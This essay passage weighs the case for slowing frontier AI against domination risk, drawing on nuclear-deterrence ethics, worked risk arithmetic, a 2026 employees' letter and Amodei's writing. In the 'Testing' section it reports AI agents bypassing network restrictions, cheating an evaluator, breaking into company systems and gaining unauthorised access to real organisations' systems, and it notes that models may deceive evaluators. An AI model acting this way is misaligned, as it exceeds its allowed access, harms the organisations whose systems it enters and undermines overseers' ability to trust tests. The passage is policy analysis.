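In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued, Gan reports, that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). But he also fears domination. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage about China that he wrote in January: "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

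His position therefore holds only if a year or two of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe enough to justify any increase in the risk of domination. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped advancing. If so, American companies could delay by about a year and keep their lead, but a two-year delay would probably require rivals to slow as well. Making it harder for rivals to catch up would also help. Willison notes on his weblog that in July Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

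*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories want the United States to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for a slowdown now, so they can make a weaker claim than Amodei. They need only think that slowing may become necessary, that someone will recognise when it does, and that the tools will work.

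Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous, so that continuing carries a 24 per cent risk of extinction, and a 70 per cent chance that the risk is only 4 per cent. The average risk is 10 per cent. If governments can recognise the dangerous case and halve its risk by slowing together, the average falls to 6.4 per cent, and nobody has to slow down in the safer case. If they recognise the danger only half the time, it falls to 8.2 per cent. The case for the letter therefore depends less on how high the average risk is than on whether warning signs will appear in time.

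The American government has put winning the AI race first. TVW describes President Trump as stressing victory over China, signing orders to limit state regulation, and preferring a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release. Defending this policy by its consequences requires claiming that if America slowed down alone, the chance of Chinese domination would rise a good deal and the chance of extinction would fall very little. If extinction is 50 times as bad as domination, a rise of 7 percentage points in the chance of domination outweighs the benefit of slowing only if slowing cuts the chance of extinction by less than 0.14 points.

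Someone who accepts LeCun's estimate can easily make that claim, because no policy could reduce the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. Extinction would then have to be over 700 times as bad as domination to justify the same 7-point rise. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent has to argue that American restraint would barely reduce it, perhaps because other countries would soon build the same systems.

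Either argument is mainly an objection to the United States slowing down alone. If China slowed too, the United States would not lose its lead, so an opponent of an agreement would also have to argue that China would refuse or cheat, or that slowing has other drawbacks. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the two countries cooperate on a temporary pause. Kokotajlo told Semafor that avoiding the risks is necessary to enjoy the growth.

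### Where the nuclear analogy holds

People in the AI debate often compare AI with nuclear weapons, though usually to make a narrower point. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This is a judgement about the risk's importance, so people who disagree about every policy in the table could sign it. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. If so, unilateral restraint matters more, because it may be the only kind available.

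#### Benefits

The main benefit expected from deterrence was protection, whereas AI might also bring cures and wealth, so slowing AI development could delay benefits of a kind that disarmament did not put at risk. In the strictest of Gan's policies, a company does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even if the research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. But customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

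If delaying the benefits in the invented case is as bad as a further 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of domination, the break-even point for slowing alone rises from 2.3 to 4, or from 14 to 24 if slowing has the smaller effect on extinction. Counting this loss makes continuing easier to defend, but it doesn't help determine how much slowing would reduce the risk.

The benefits of AI also make it harder to defend continued development with Kavka's moral argument for deterrence, which applied only to preventing losses. A government can use that argument to justify continuing in order to avoid domination, but not in order to make its citizens richer. Cures are harder to classify, because they are benefits that also prevent deaths.

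#### Testing

Researchers can run the same AI system thousands of times, change its training or safeguards, and see whether it behaves better. This evidence about the effect of a safety measure is a substantial advantage. The Cold War record lacks similar evidence for disarmament, because nobody could repeatedly disarm a superpower and count the attacks that followed.

Investigators could study what AI agents had done in the incidents of 2026 in far more detail than historians can study the decisions of a Soviet submarine crew. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions between May and July, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access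 to real organisations' systems.

Tests cannot show how often an incident like OpenAI's would lead to extinction if the system were much more capable. *Who Can Say No?* endorses a panel's conclusion that stopping the OpenAI incident gives no assurance about controlling stronger systems. Test results are also less reliable when models try to deceive evaluators. Testing therefore weakens the nuclear lesson for existing systems, but much less for the ones people fear most. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what happens when AI systems design better AI systems. Goodin makes a similar complaint about theories of nuclear war.

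#### Staging

A company can develop AI in stages and stop between them. A government could slow its companies for three months, see how much safer the models became and how quickly rivals caught up, and decide whether to go on. McMahan saw a similar advantage in moving to minimal deterrence before giving up the last weapons. With AI, the steps can be smaller and the results can come sooner, so a government can learn something about both changes in probability before committing.

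This works only while mistakes are recoverable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month as an example of a rule that outside assessors could help enforce. If three companies each used their full allowance for 18 months and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. A series of cautious stages can therefore add up to a reckless policy, just as a small annual risk of nuclear war adds up to a large one over a century.

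#### The number of actors

Nuclear disarmament at least ruled out a two-sided nuclear war with the rival, but if a country stops developing AI, someone else's system could still kill its people. Suppose five developers each carry an independent 2 per cent risk of causing extinction, which makes the total risk about 9.6 per cent. If one stops and the others carry on, the total falls only to 7.8 per cent. If all five halve their risk, it falls to 4.9 per cent. The difference between slowing alone and slowing together therefore matters even more with many AI developers than with two nuclear rivals.

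It also makes an agreement harder to reach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing the same dilemma that Gauthier saw in disarmament. But several of them are in one country, whose government can regulate them all. Cold War America had no comparable power over the Soviet Union. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, ending the contest among three companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordination. Domestic regulation could therefore remove much of the pressure to race, though the rivalry between countries would remain.

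#### Who would dominate

In the nuclear comparisons, the threat of domination came from the rival, and disarming could only increase it. Rapid AI progress might also lead to authoritarian rule at home. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, if progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Amodei has called AI companies a danger because they control computing power and influence their users. LeCun, who dismisses fears of an AI takeover, thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger.

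Counting the risk of authoritarian rule at home can change which policy is better under Kavka's principle. Suppose this risk raises the total chance of disaster from 15 to 21 per cent for continuing, and from 19 to 20 per cent for slowing alone. Slowing is then the better choice. A government that wants to protect political freedom therefore cannot assume, as supporters of deterrence did, that the way to protect it is to stay ahead of a rival.
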